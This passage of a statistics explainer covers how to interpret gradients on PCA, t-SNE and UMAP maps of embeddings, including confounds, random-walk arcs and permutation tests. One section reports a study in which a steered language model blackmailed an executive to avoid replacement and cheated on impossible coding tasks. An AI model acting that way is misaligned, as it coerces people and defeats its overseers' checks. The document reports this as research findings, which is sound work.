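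rating ≈ b₀ + (b₁v₁ + b₂v₂)·(x − m).

The direction is therefore w = b₁v₁ + b₂v₂, which is 0.6v₁ + 0.3v₂ in the example. If the embedding's first number has a weight of 0.05 in v₁ and 0.01 in v₂, its weight in w is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.033. We repeat this for the other 999 numbers to complete w, then divide w by 0.67 to give it length 1. We can now score a new sentence from its embedding without putting it on the map.

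For the five sentences A to E, the arrow (0.32, 1.06) on the map converts back to the embedding direction (0.71, 0.85), about three degrees from the direction (0.6, 0.8) used to introduce scores. The two are this close because those embeddings have only two dimensions, so the map leaves nothing out.

If the software divided each embedding dimension by its standard deviation before PCA, we have to divide the corresponding weight in w by the same number before using w on the original embeddings. If it standardised the map's coordinates, we first have to divide b₁ and b₂ by the coordinates' original standard deviations.

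### How far the recovered direction can be from the best one

Every direction read from a PCA map lies in the map's plane, but the direction that best predicts the rating may lie mostly outside it. Let u be that direction, scaled to length 1. The part of u in the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂ has squared length (u·v₁)² + (u·v₂)². If u·v₁ = 0.16 and u·v₂ = 0.12, this is 0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04, so only 4% of the squared length of u is in the plane.

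The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For any direction of length 1 in the plane, the cosine with u depends only on the part of u in the plane. That part has length √0.04 = 0.2, so however carefully we fit the arrow, its cosine with u can't exceed 0.2 and the angle between them is at least 78 degrees. The plane still contains more of u than we would expect by chance. It holds 4% of u's squared length, while a given plane in 1,000 dimensions holds on average only 0.2% of a random direction's squared length.

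A high map R² does not rule this out. Suppose the ratings follow u exactly, and the embeddings have a variance of 50 along the first component, 30 along the second and 1 in every other direction. The first two components then contribute 0.0256 × 50 + 0.0144 × 30 = 1.71 to the rating's variance, and the other 998 directions contribute 0.96. Map R² is 1.71/2.67 = 0.64, which would show up as an obvious gradient. The arrow still has a cosine of only 0.2 with u. It predicts well because these sentences vary most along the first two components. On new sentences that varied equally in all directions, the same arrow would predict ratings with an R² of 0.04.

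The difference also matters for interventions, because pushing a model's activations one unit along the arrow moves them only 0.2 units along u. Most of the push goes into directions unrelated to the rating. Finding u requires a regression on the full embedding.

### Why this fails for t-SNE and UMAP

We can run the same regression on a t-SNE or UMAP map, and the arrow and map R² will correctly describe the picture. But we can't carry the arrow back to the embedding space, because doing so requires replacing z₁ with v₁·(x − m), and these methods have no such formula. The same step to the right may correspond to a change of topic in one part of the map and a change of length in another, so no single list of 1,000 weights corresponds to the arrow.

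The same goes for MDS maps that preserve only the order of the distances, like the map of facial expressions. Classical scaling with straight-line distances is an exception because it gives the same picture as PCA.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) connects a PCA map with both human ratings and interventions. The study examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, represents 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".

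They first had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through things like behaviour and dialogue. They recorded the model's activations on each story, averaged them from the 50th token onwards, and then averaged over all the stories for an emotion. Finally, they subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average, which left one vector per emotion.

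These vectors sometimes responded to things other than emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that accounted for half the variance in those activations, and removed those components from the emotion vectors. They report that their main findings held without this step.

The first principal component of the 171 vectors explains 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15% and separates serene, reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. Across the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier study of human ratings, the first component correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second at 0.66 with arousal (how intense it is).

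These correlations are with single axes, and squaring them gives R² values of 0.66 and 0.44. An arrow fitted to both coordinates would do at least as well on the same 45 emotions. It might do noticeably better for arousal, which Sofroniew and colleagues found spread across the second and third components at some layers. They do not find the overall pattern surprising, and expect that a simple embedding model applied to the same stories might give a similar one.

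Each point on this map is an average of 1,200 stories, while each point on our map of 200 sentences is a single text. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual stories, and because every emotion had the same 100 topics, differences in topic should largely cancel out too. In a map of individual stories, topic and style would probably account for much more of the variance, and valence might not appear in the first two components. The correlation of 0.81 is evidence that the model arranges emotion concepts by pleasantness, but it doesn't measure how well the same axis would predict readers' ratings of a single sentence.

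The study also found that very similar maps can come from different directions in the full space. The researchers made new vectors from dialogues in which the two speakers felt different emotions. One set represented the current speaker's emotion, and the other represented the other person's. The similarities between emotions were much the same in both sets, so PCA maps of the two should look alike. But the two vectors for each emotion were nearly perpendicular. A valence arrow could therefore appear in the same place on both maps and correspond to quite different directions in the full space.

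### What the interventions tested

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the emotion vectors affect the model's behaviour. In one experiment, they asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across the 35 emotions tested, vectors whose activation had tracked the model's preferences more closely before steering also changed those preferences more when added (r = 0.85).

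In another experiment, an earlier version of the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% with a small push along "desperate", and in none with an equally small push along "calm". On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time with a strong push against "desperate" and about 70% of the time with a strong push towards it.

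These effects are large, but they do not show that the model uses the valence axis from the map, because the steering experiments in the main text all used the vectors of individual emotions rather than the first principal component. That component has 26% of the variance, so on average about a quarter of the emotion vectors' squared length lies along it, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.5. Steering along "desperate" therefore also moves the activations in many directions that have little to do with pleasantness.

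Steering towards "happy" reduced blackmail, but so did steering towards "sad", and Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence (how pleasant an emotion is) does not drive the behaviour alone. Valence more plausibly explains the choices between activities, where pleasant emotions generally raised an activity's score. A direct test would be to steer along the first component, and then along each emotion vector with its first-component part removed. If the model's preferences changed in the first case but hardly at all in the second, that would be good evidence that they depend on the axis visible in the map.

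## Gradients that appear without a concept direction

Ratings can change smoothly across a map even if the embeddings have no direction for the concept. Another property may affect both the map and the ratings, the items may form a sequence, or someone may have chosen the view for its colours. t-SNE and UMAP also introduce distortions that change how strong, continuous and orderly a gradient looks.

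### Confounds

A *confound* is another property that varies with the rating and that the map may track instead. Suppose that sentence length correlates with the pleasantness rating at 0.6 in our set of 200 sentences. Suppose too that the first principal component measures only length, and that the embeddings hold no other information about pleasantness. The first component then correlates with the ratings at 0.6, so map R² is 0.36. The colours change visibly from one side of the map to the other, as they would if the component tracked pleasantness itself.

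The quickest check is to recolour the same map by length. If the length gradient is stronger than the original gradient and runs in the same direction, length may explain the original. In this example, length would have a map R² of 1.

The old PCA map of turtle shells is a real example. De Bodt and colleagues note that females of the species are larger than males. A map of shell measurements that spreads the turtles out by size will therefore partly separate the sexes, and it will also partly sort the turtles by anything else that correlates with size. To find out whether male and female shells differ in other ways, we would have to compare males and females of the same size.

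The first of two standard ways to make such a comparison is to *regress out* the confound. We predict each rating from the sentence's length, then subtract the prediction from the actual rating. A sentence rated 5.5 with a predicted rating of 5.0 gets +0.5. In the example, these differences are uncorrelated with the first component, so the gradient disappears when we colour the map by them.

Real components rarely reflect a single property. Suppose the first component correlates at 0.9 with length and at 0.7 with pleasantness. Since length and pleasantness correlate at 0.6, length alone would produce a correlation of only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 between the component and pleasantness. If we remove length from both the component and the ratings, the residuals correlate at 0.46, an R² of 0.21. Removing length only from the ratings would give an R² of 0.04, because most of the variation in the component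 would still be due to length.

The second way is *matching*, in which we pair each pleasant sentence with an unpleasant one of the same length, discard the unpaired sentences, and redraw the map. Matching does not assume a straight-line relationship between length and rating, but it may leave far fewer than 200 sentences. Matching is easier when collecting the data, as Sofroniew and colleagues did by using the same 100 topics for every emotion.

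Neither method corrects for an unmeasured confound, and both can remove too much. If happy events take more words to describe, some of the variation we attribute to length is due to pleasantness. If a gradient disappears after the correction, the model may still represent pleasantness, but we cannot separate the two explanations using these sentences. Fitted probes have the same problem, as a later section discusses.

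### Ordered data and random walks

A random walk is a sequence of points in which each point is the previous one plus a random step. The steps are unrelated and the walk has no destination, but a PCA plot of it can look as if it follows a direction. In five dimensions the plotted path is irregular. With 250 steps in 25 dimensions it is much more regular. In 100 and 500 dimensions it is a smooth arc that moves steadily from one side to the other along the first component, and one way and then back along the second. Plotting the first component against the third or fourth gives equally smooth curves with more bends.

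This happens because random steps in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If each step has length 1, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two points is roughly the number of steps between them. Points ten steps apart are about √10 ≈ 3.2 units apart, wherever they fall in the walk. A PCA map depends only on the distances between points, so all such walks give practically the same picture.

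Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what that picture is when the walk is long and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. After t of n steps, the walk's position on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and component k carries a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance:

| Component | Share of variance | Path during the walk |
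|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | From one end to the other |
| 2 | 15% | To the far end and back |
| 3 | 7% | To the far end, back, and across again |

The arc is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The slowest wave has the most variance because each point is the sum of all the steps before it, and adding up steps magnifies slow changes more than quick ones. The formula very closely matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. It does not depend on the exact distribution of the steps, provided they average zero, have finite variance and spread over far more dimensions than there are steps.

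Someone who did not know this could easily mistake the map for a discovery. Two components account for 76% of the variance, which usually suggests that the data have a simple structure. If we colour the points by step number, the formula gives a map R² of 0.99, but this gradient shows only that the points came in order.

The problem can arise whenever a map is coloured by layer, training step or position in a text, or by a rating that drifts with one of these. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer adds its output to the activations it receives. The activations of one token through Mistral-7B's 32 layers are a running sum of 32 steps in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even if the layers' contributions were unrelated, the PCA map would show an arc. An analyst might conclude that the first component measures something that builds up with depth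 and the second something that peaks in the middle layers.

Training is similar, since each update adds a small change to the model's parameters. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps. The PCA curves from 1,500 steps in the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was a larger first component, which they interpret as a steady drift in one direction. The network may still have been learning, but the smooth curves alone are not enough to distinguish learning from aimless movement.

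Position in a text fits less closely, because a token's activations are not the previous token's plus a step. But PCA depends only on the distances between items, so a similar arc can appear if items steadily become less alike as they get further apart. If our 200 sentences came in order from a story that drifts from one scene to another and ends happily, pleasantness could line up with the arc because both change over the course of the story. Unrelated sentences from different sources do not have this problem.

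The arc also weakens if something pulls the walk back towards a fixed point. In simulations of 1,000 steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a pull of 0.01% of the distance to that point per step made almost no difference. The curves started to deviate visibly at 0.1% and were unrecognisable at 10%.

Researchers who study how models develop during training point out that these curves can still contain real information. If a process goes through stages, PCA may arrange them in order along the first component, so that position along it tracks how far the process has developed. The second component then reverses direction near the middle of development, which need not be the middle in time. The researchers have seen this in a few systems, but the general claim is a conjecture with only a partial proof.

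The position of the turn is therefore worth checking. In a plain random walk of 1,000 steps, it comes at about step 500. A turn at step 200 would suggest that the process is not a uniform walk. The process may have stages, but large early steps can also distort the curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that whole training runs resembled random walks whose steps shrink over time.

A more direct comparison is to shuffle the differences between successive points, add them up again and redraw the map. This keeps the sizes of the steps and their overall drift but destroys any stages. If the new map has the same arc and the same turn, neither is evidence of stages. The usual test against chance, shuffling the ratings, is misleading here because it also destroys their order, and almost any rating that changes slowly fits a smooth arc better than its shuffled versions do.

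### Choosing the view for its colours

Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved that n points in at least n − 1 dimensions have a flat projection similar to any two-dimensional arrangement of n points we specify. The points must not include exact duplicates or similar redundancies, and the arrangement must not be a single line. Our 200 sentences have 1,000 dimensions, more than the 199 required. Some projection therefore puts them in perfect order of pleasantness from left to right, and another arranges them to spell out a word.

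Giving every sentence a chosen horizontal position means solving 200 equations, one per sentence, with 1,000 unknown weights. A solution almost always exists, for the same reason that some w reproduces even random ratings exactly. The vertical positions add another 200 equations, and enough dimensions remain to make the two axes perpendicular and equal in scale.

Pires and Branco showed this on real data. They took 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels, and found a projection that matched an arbitrary pattern of points. They also took 62 tissue samples, each measured on 2,000 genes, and found a projection that cleanly separated the 22 normal samples from the 40 tumours. A projection could have separated any other 22 samples just as cleanly, so this separation is not in itself a medical finding.

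The effect can persist when there are fewer dimensions than points. When Pires and Branco kept only a random subset of the 2,000 genes, they could no longer reproduce the pattern exactly, but the best view still showed a noticeable gap between the two groups with just ten genes.

The theorem is about which views exist, so it is a problem only for someone who searches among them. A single PCA run avoids the problem because PCA chooses the view without using the ratings. In that view, random ratings get an average map R² of only about 0.01.

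How far a search can go depends on how many components it covers. For random ratings, the best direction within the first k components has an average R² of k/199:

| Components searched | Average R² of the best direction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 199 | 1.00 |

Rotating a three-dimensional PCA map until the colours line up is therefore fairly harmless with 200 sentences. A tour through the first 50 components is much riskier, because someone who stopped at the best frame could see a correlation of about 0.5 between random ratings and position on the page.

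To check whether a gradient came from searching through views, we keep the weights of the two axes fixed, project sentences that played no part in choosing the view, and colour them by their ratings. If the gradient came from the search, the colours of the new points look randomly mixed. Trying many ratings on a single map is also a search, and the next section covers the problems this causes.

Pires and Branco also show a problem with whitening, a step some analysts use to prepare data, which rescales the principal components to have equal variance. If n points have at least n − 1 dimensions, whitening puts every point at the same distance from every other point. For 200 sentences the distance is √398, or about 20, whatever the sentences are. There is then no direction of greatest variance for PCA to find, and no point has closer neighbours for t-SNE to preserve.

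### How t-SNE exaggerates differences

t-SNE and UMAP do not use the ratings either, but they can change how large a difference appears, break a continuous range into pieces, and put separate groups in an order that means nothing.

Suppose the 200 sentences fall into three topics with average ratings of 2, 4 and 6, and the three groups are equally far from each other in the full space. With a random start, t-SNE might place the groups in a row. If each group is equally likely to land in the middle, the group with an average of 4 will land there a third of the time, and the map will show a gradient from one edge to the other. Running t-SNE again from other starting positions would show that the gradient depends on the start.

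*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE map cannot show how well separated groups are in the full space. It measures separation by the *silhouette score*, which compares each point's average distance to its own group with that to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are far apart relative to their size, and 0 means they are hardly separated. For any dataset with well-separated groups, there is another with a score arbitrarily close to 0 and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity.

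The proof relies on t-SNE being unaffected when the same amount is added to every squared distance. The probability formula given earlier contains exp(−d²/2σ²) in both the numerator and the denominator. Adding a constant C to every d² multiplies all these terms by exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels out. In the earlier example, with neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. The third neighbour is now only 4% further away than the first, instead of three times as far, but the probabilities are still 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

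Bergam and colleagues tried this on measurements of 2,638 blood cells. They built an "impostor" dataset with much weaker separation between the groups, and its t-SNE map looked almost identical to the original map. The impostor kept the order of the distances, so each cell still had the same nearest neighbours.

These results are about clusters, but the cancellation applies to any arrangement, including a continuous one. A t-SNE map may stretch from very unpleasant sentences at one end to very pleasant ones at the other even if all 200 embeddings are almost equally far apart. A long gradient is therefore not evidence that pleasantness accounts for much of the difference between embeddings. On a PCA map, the share of variance on each axis provides a measure of this.

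The cancellation can also be useful. Random noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE may filter it out, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their simulations, two groups stayed visible on the map as the number of dimensions rose from 250 to 4,000, even though the distances between points became more alike.

When distances are nearly equal, however, t-SNE is extremely sensitive to small differences between them. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and obtained several completely different maps by choosing changes of at most 1% to the squared distances. They proved that suitable changes, however small, can produce any map t-SNE can make. This is a worst case, since few real datasets contain changes chosen to mislead, but distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal.

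They also found that a few extra points can hide a pattern. With 400 points in two groups in 2,000 dimensions, adding one point at the average position destroyed the separation on the t-SNE map, because the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. In a set of 2,225 BBC news articles with 1,024-dimensional embeddings, adding 220 such points halved the map's silhouette score. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not have this effect, because t-SNE drew them as ordinary members of the existing groups.

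UMAP behaved similarly in their preliminary experiments. The impostor's map again looked like the original's, although the groups moved around, and small changes to equal distances again gave very different maps. Adding a single point disrupted the map less than it did with t-SNE.

Earlier theorems, which Bergam and colleagues review, guarantee that t-SNE displays groups that are round and far enough apart in the full space. Someone looking at a map has to make the reverse inference, from clear groups in the map to clear groups in the data, and the new results concern that inference.

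### Breaks in a continuous range

A small change in an embedding moves its point only slightly on a PCA map, but t-SNE and UMAP do not guarantee this. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied the problem by keeping a finished map fixed and adding one new point to it. In one experiment, the original data came from two overlapping clouds, and the new point's embedding moved in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Near the halfway mark, a move of 1% of the distance made the point jump from one group to the other on the map.

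The new point jumps because it has two good positions on the map, one in each group, with worse positions in between. A slight change in the embedding can change which of the two is better. Sentences of middling pleasantness could be pulled to one side or the other in the same way, making an even range of ratings look like two categories.

They also explain why a low perplexity breaks maps into fragments. The new point can then get stuck in any of many small local optima, so the fragments form in arbitrary places.

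Most of their examples involve groups, but one is a continuous gradient. They took 1,000 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and coloured them by their angle along the spiral. The colour changes smoothly along the sheet, which has no gaps. At a perplexity of 150, t-SNE cut the sheet into two separate pieces. Anyone who saw only the map might conclude there were two types of item, each with its own range.

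Liu and colleagues look for such breaks with a *perturbation score*, which is how far a point moves on the map when its embedding changes moderately. The highest scores in the Swiss roll map lay along the cut. For our 200 sentences, high scores along the boundary between a pleasant and an unpleasant group would suggest the gap is an artefact. Low scores would not prove the gap is real, because Liu and colleagues note that their method may miss distortions with other causes, such as the points' starting positions.

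Similar breaks may occur in maps of neural network activations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) examined a network that decodes radio signals. Grouping its activations after UMAP gave 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Grouping them without UMAP gave 139 clusters that were easier to interpret, some of which corresponded to very noisy or very clean signals. The paper suggests that UMAP broke the space into pieces, but does not prove it.

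Biologists have the same difficulty with cells that develop gradually from one type into another. In *EmbedOR* (2025), t-SNE and especially UMAP broke such a path into fragments, although the paper was also promoting its own method. *RNA velocity unraveled* reports a simulation in which the true direction of change was known. A linear map of the estimated directions was accurate, but on a non-linear map many arrows rotated, and some made cells appear to develop in the opposite direction. An arrow on a t-SNE or UMAP map can therefore point the wrong way along a gradient.

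Redrawing the map from slightly different data can also reveal unstable features. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) reports tests in which adding noise made continuous paths on a t-SNE map less distinct. Distances varied much more across random resamples on UMAP maps than on t-SNE maps. A break that moves or closes when we leave out 20 of the 200 sentences is probably not a feature of the embeddings.

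### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists disagree about how much these distortions matter in practice. They use t-SNE and UMAP to draw maps in which each point is a cell, described by the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that the maps are so unreliable that they are counterproductive even for exploring data.

They first checked whether the maps preserved neighbours, as both methods are supposed to do. For each cell, they compared its 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average dissimilarity between the two sets was consistently above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. A score of 0.7 means about 14 of the 30 neighbours are shared, so on average more than half of a cell's neighbours on the map were not among its 30 nearest in the data.

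Larger distances were unreliable too. Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps correlated with those in the original data at 0.4 or less. They also picked small sets of cells that were all equally close together and others that were all equally far apart, and the two kinds of set looked the same on the UMAP map.

Chari and Pachter trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in any chosen shape, including an elephant, while keeping distances as accurate as possible. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They argue that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP maps are therefore arbitrary too, and that researchers will tend to choose whichever settings give the picture they expect.

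Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) repeated the elephant comparison in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* and got the same numbers, but they dispute what the numbers mean. Both measures are about distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve, so Lause and colleagues added measures of what the methods do try to preserve. One was how accurately a cell's type could be predicted from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. This accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on every dataset and below 62% for the elephant and for two-dimensional PCA.

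They agree that the maps lose many exact neighbours. t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15% and 40% of the ten nearest, and the other two maps kept less than 5%. They think accuracy is high because the replacements are also close by in the original data and usually have the same type. A sentence's nearest neighbour on a map might be its fortieth nearest in the original data, which would matter little if all forty have similar ratings.

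The cell types originally came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues checked this with simulated cells whose true types were known, and got the same result. They refute the claim that t-SNE and UMAP maps are as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped map, but deliberately don't address the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper.

Chari and Pachter found that changing the number of neighbours could break continuous paths, reverse them or create new ones. They also used UMAP to map Swiss rolls, and none of the maps recovered the original sheet. At some settings, the maps contained separate islands with neighbours scrambled. The accuracy figures from Lause and colleagues are for cell types, which are categories, so they do not measure whether the maps preserve a continuous order.

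Their evidence still somewhat supports reading gradients locally. If the nearest points on the map come from the same region of the full space, the average colour of a small patch should be roughly the average rating in that region. The evidence is much weaker for a gradient's overall shape, such as whether it runs in one direction from end to end. Two-dimensional PCA best preserved the distances between types, so it is the better choice for judging a broad trend, even though it mixes up neighbours.

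Both sides agree that these maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for quantitative analysis. Lause and colleagues would still use them to form hypotheses, if researchers test each one on the original high-dimensional data. Chari and Pachter would rather skip the map and start with an analysis designed for the question.

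## Testing a visible gradient against chance

Ratings unrelated to the embeddings will sometimes line up with a map by chance, and a researcher who tries more maps and ratings is more likely to find such a match. Several tests estimate how easily chance could produce a given gradient. The easiest needs no new data or observers, so it is a sensible place to start.

### Shuffling the ratings

A *permutation test* repeats an analysis with the ratings shuffled among the items. For our 200 sentences, the steps are:

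1. Regress the ratings on the two map coordinates and note the map R².
2. Reassign the 200 ratings to the sentences at random, leaving the map as it is.
3. Refit the regression and note the new R².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled results.

The *p-value* is the share of all 1,000 results, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. If 4 shuffles match or exceed the real result, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a gradient this strong.

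With 200 sentences and two coordinates, the map R² for shuffled ratings averages 2/199, or about 0.01, and exceeds 0.03 one time in twenty. You can get nearly the same answer without shuffling by calculating the chance of reaching a given R² by luck as (1 − R²)^98.5, where the exponent is (200 − 3)/2. For an R² of 0.05, this chance is 0.006. Both methods assume that the sentences are independent of each other, and the formula also assumes that the ratings roughly follow a bell curve.

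These thresholds are low. The map R² of 0.34 in the earlier example, with correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, is far above anything shuffling would produce. If PCA produced the map without using the ratings and the gradient is obvious, a confound is usually a more likely explanation than luck.

The same procedure works for t-SNE and UMAP maps, although a straight-line regression may miss the pattern. One alternative is to measure the average difference in rating between each sentence and its ten nearest neighbours on the map. Another is to add the squared terms and the product z₁z₂ to the regression, but this also makes it easier to fit noise, so the average R² for shuffled ratings rises to 0.025 and the one-in-twenty threshold to about 0.055.

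A gradient too weak to see can still pass the test. On a map of 24,000 abstracts, any R² above 0.00025 would pass. *Data Visualization* (Cook, 2015), a set of lecture slides, includes an analysis of nearly half a million flights at Seattle–Tacoma airport. The time between flights differed between the best and worst wind directions with a p-value of at most 10⁻¹⁵, but 31 of the other 34 directions also showed significant differences. According to the analysis, this was due to the amount of data and not to differences of any practical use.

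### The cost of trying many ratings

Suppose we colour the map by 20 ratings, such as formality and humour, none of which is related to the embeddings or to the other ratings. Each has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.03, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of ratings, which raises the R² that each must reach:

| Ratings tried | Chance that at least one exceeds 0.03 | Corrected threshold for map R² |
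|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.07 |

The threshold rises slowly with the number of maps tried. Even 640 coloured maps, from 20 ratings at each of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, raise it only to about 0.09. Trying many ratings is therefore a serious problem only for faint gradients, as long as the sentences are independent.

The correction is stricter than necessary if the ratings are correlated, as pleasantness and warmth probably are. To account for this, we shuffle the ratings across sentences but keep each sentence's 20 ratings together, which preserves the correlations between them. After each shuffle, we record the highest of the 20 map R² values. A gradient in the unshuffled ratings passes if its R² is higher than 95% of these maxima.

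The number of ratings tried has to include unreported ones. A researcher who looks at 20 colourings and publishes the best one needs the threshold for 20. Different layers, perplexities and wordings of the rating question also count if the researcher chose among them by looking at the colours.

### Grouped and ordered items

Suppose the 200 sentences come from 20 stories, ten from each. Sentences from the same story tend to lie close together on the map and have similar ratings. In the extreme case, all ten share one position and one rating, so there are effectively only 20 observations. The map R² then averages 2/19, or 0.11, by chance alone, and exceeds 0.30 one time in twenty.

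An ordinary shuffle breaks up the stories and still sets the R² threshold at 0.03. A gradient with an R² of 0.20 would pass easily, even though one at least that strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

The solution is to allow only shuffles that preserve the grouping. We can move each story's ten ratings as a block to another story, which tests whether pleasant stories lie in a different part of the map from unpleasant ones. Or we can shuffle the ratings only within each story, which tests whether pleasantness varies with position on the map among sentences that share a plot and style. Cook uses the second approach to study the gap between boys' and girls' maths scores in different countries. She shuffles the gender labels within each country, so differences between countries can't create a gap.

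For consecutive sentences from a single text, we can shift the ratings along by a random number of places and move those that fall off the end to the beginning. The shifted ratings still change slowly from sentence to sentence, as the real ones do. But there are only 199 such shifts, and neighbouring shifts give similar results. If pleasantness rises steadily from the first sentence to the last, we cannot tell by rearranging this one text whether pleasantness is related to the embeddings or both just changed as the text went on. To tell, we need several texts in which pleasantness changes in different ways.

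### Colouring the other half of the sentences

Shuffling the ratings on a finished map doesn't account for how the researcher chose that map. They may have rotated it, switched layers or dropped a few outliers until the colours looked smooth, but nobody made these adjustments for the shuffled ratings. Holding back half the sentences until the map is chosen, then testing the gradient on them, accounts for all these choices, including unrecorded ones.

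We split the 200 sentences at random and use the first 100 to make every decision, including the average embedding, the two lists of weights v₁ and v₂, and the arrow. Keeping these fixed, we place the other 100 sentences on the map, colour them by their ratings, and calculate the correlation between rating and position along the arrow. If the two are unrelated, this correlation will be further from zero than about 0.20 one time in twenty.

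Finding a direction in one half of the data and testing it in the other can show whether its fit is just a result of searching through many components, such as the 50 principal components described earlier. With random ratings, the best direction has an average R² of 50/99, or 0.51, in the first half, but only about 0.01 in the second.

The second half can test the gradient only once, because it becomes part of the search if the researcher looks at it and then adjusts the view. Sentences from the same story should all go into the same half. Otherwise, the second half will contain near-copies of sentences in the first. The test does not rule out confounds such as sentence length, because if pleasant sentences are longer in one half, they will probably be longer in the other.

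t-SNE and UMAP have no fixed weights to carry over. Some programs can place new points on a finished map, but a point near a break may land on either side of it.

### When the method uses the ratings to choose the view

PCA can easily miss a concept that accounts for little of the variance. Some methods avoid this by using the ratings to choose the projection. But they are also much more likely to produce a spurious gradient because, as Pires and Branco proved, for any arrangement of our 200 sentences, some projection will match it.

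Liu, Anirudh and colleagues (2019), in *Function Preserving Projection for Scalable Exploration of High-Dimensional Data*, describe a method of this kind along with a way to test its results. It looks for the flat view in which a fairly simple surface best predicts the rating. In symbols, it chooses P and θ to minimise

(1/N) × the sum over all items of (fᵢ − g(Pᵀxᵢ; θ))².

Here xᵢ is the embedding of sentence i, fᵢ is its rating and N is the number of sentences. P consists of two perpendicular unit vectors of 1,000 weights each, so Pᵀxᵢ is the sentence's position on the map. The function g is a polynomial with coefficients θ that predicts the rating from that position. A polynomial of degree 1 is the tilted plane from property fitting, while higher degrees can fit curved patterns such as rings and waves. The user chooses the degree, which limits how complicated a pattern the method can find.

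The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with random weights and coefficients.
2. Take a small batch of items, place them on the map and predict their ratings.
3. Change the weights and coefficients slightly to reduce the error.
4. Replace the two lists of weights with perpendicular lists of length 1 that span the same plane.
5. Repeat with the next batch until the data run out, usually going through them several times.

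The projection is linear, so its axes are still directions in the full space, but the pattern on the map can be curved. In one experiment, Liu, Anirudh and colleagues gave 3,000 random points in 30 dimensions a rating that formed a circular pattern in one plane. Two older methods built for straight-line relationships missed the pattern, but theirs found it with a polynomial of degree 3. Such a method could also find the disc described earlier, with the most pleasant sentences at the centre, even in a plane that PCA left out.

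The chance test repeats the entire search 300 times, reshuffling the ratings each time. Each shuffled set needs its own view because the search chose the original view to fit the real ratings. Shuffling only the colours on the finished map would therefore be an unfair comparison. The real pattern counts as evidence if its error is clearly lower than the errors from the shuffled searches.

They also ran the method on random data of many sizes to see when luck could explain a good fit. Across the sizes they tested, a degree 4 polynomial with an R² of 0.5 was significant only when there were at least ten times as many samples as dimensions. In their appendix, they use a more cautious threshold and treat a ratio above 20 as usually safe. Weaker patterns need more data, and simpler polynomials need less.

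They include an example that fails, using 801 samples that each have 20,531 measurements of gene activity and one of five labels. When they treated the labels as numbers to predict by regression, the method found a view that separated all five groups. But the shuffled searches did nearly as well (p = 0.17), and the separation did not hold up when they projected samples left out of the fit.

With a classifier in place of the regression, the p-value fell to 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the groups stayed apart in the new samples. The labels were therefore related to gene activity, although the first picture, with a p-value of 0.17, was not evidence of it. The new samples deserve more trust than the exact value of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Counting 300 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/301, or about 0.003, so the smaller value must come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the shuffled results.

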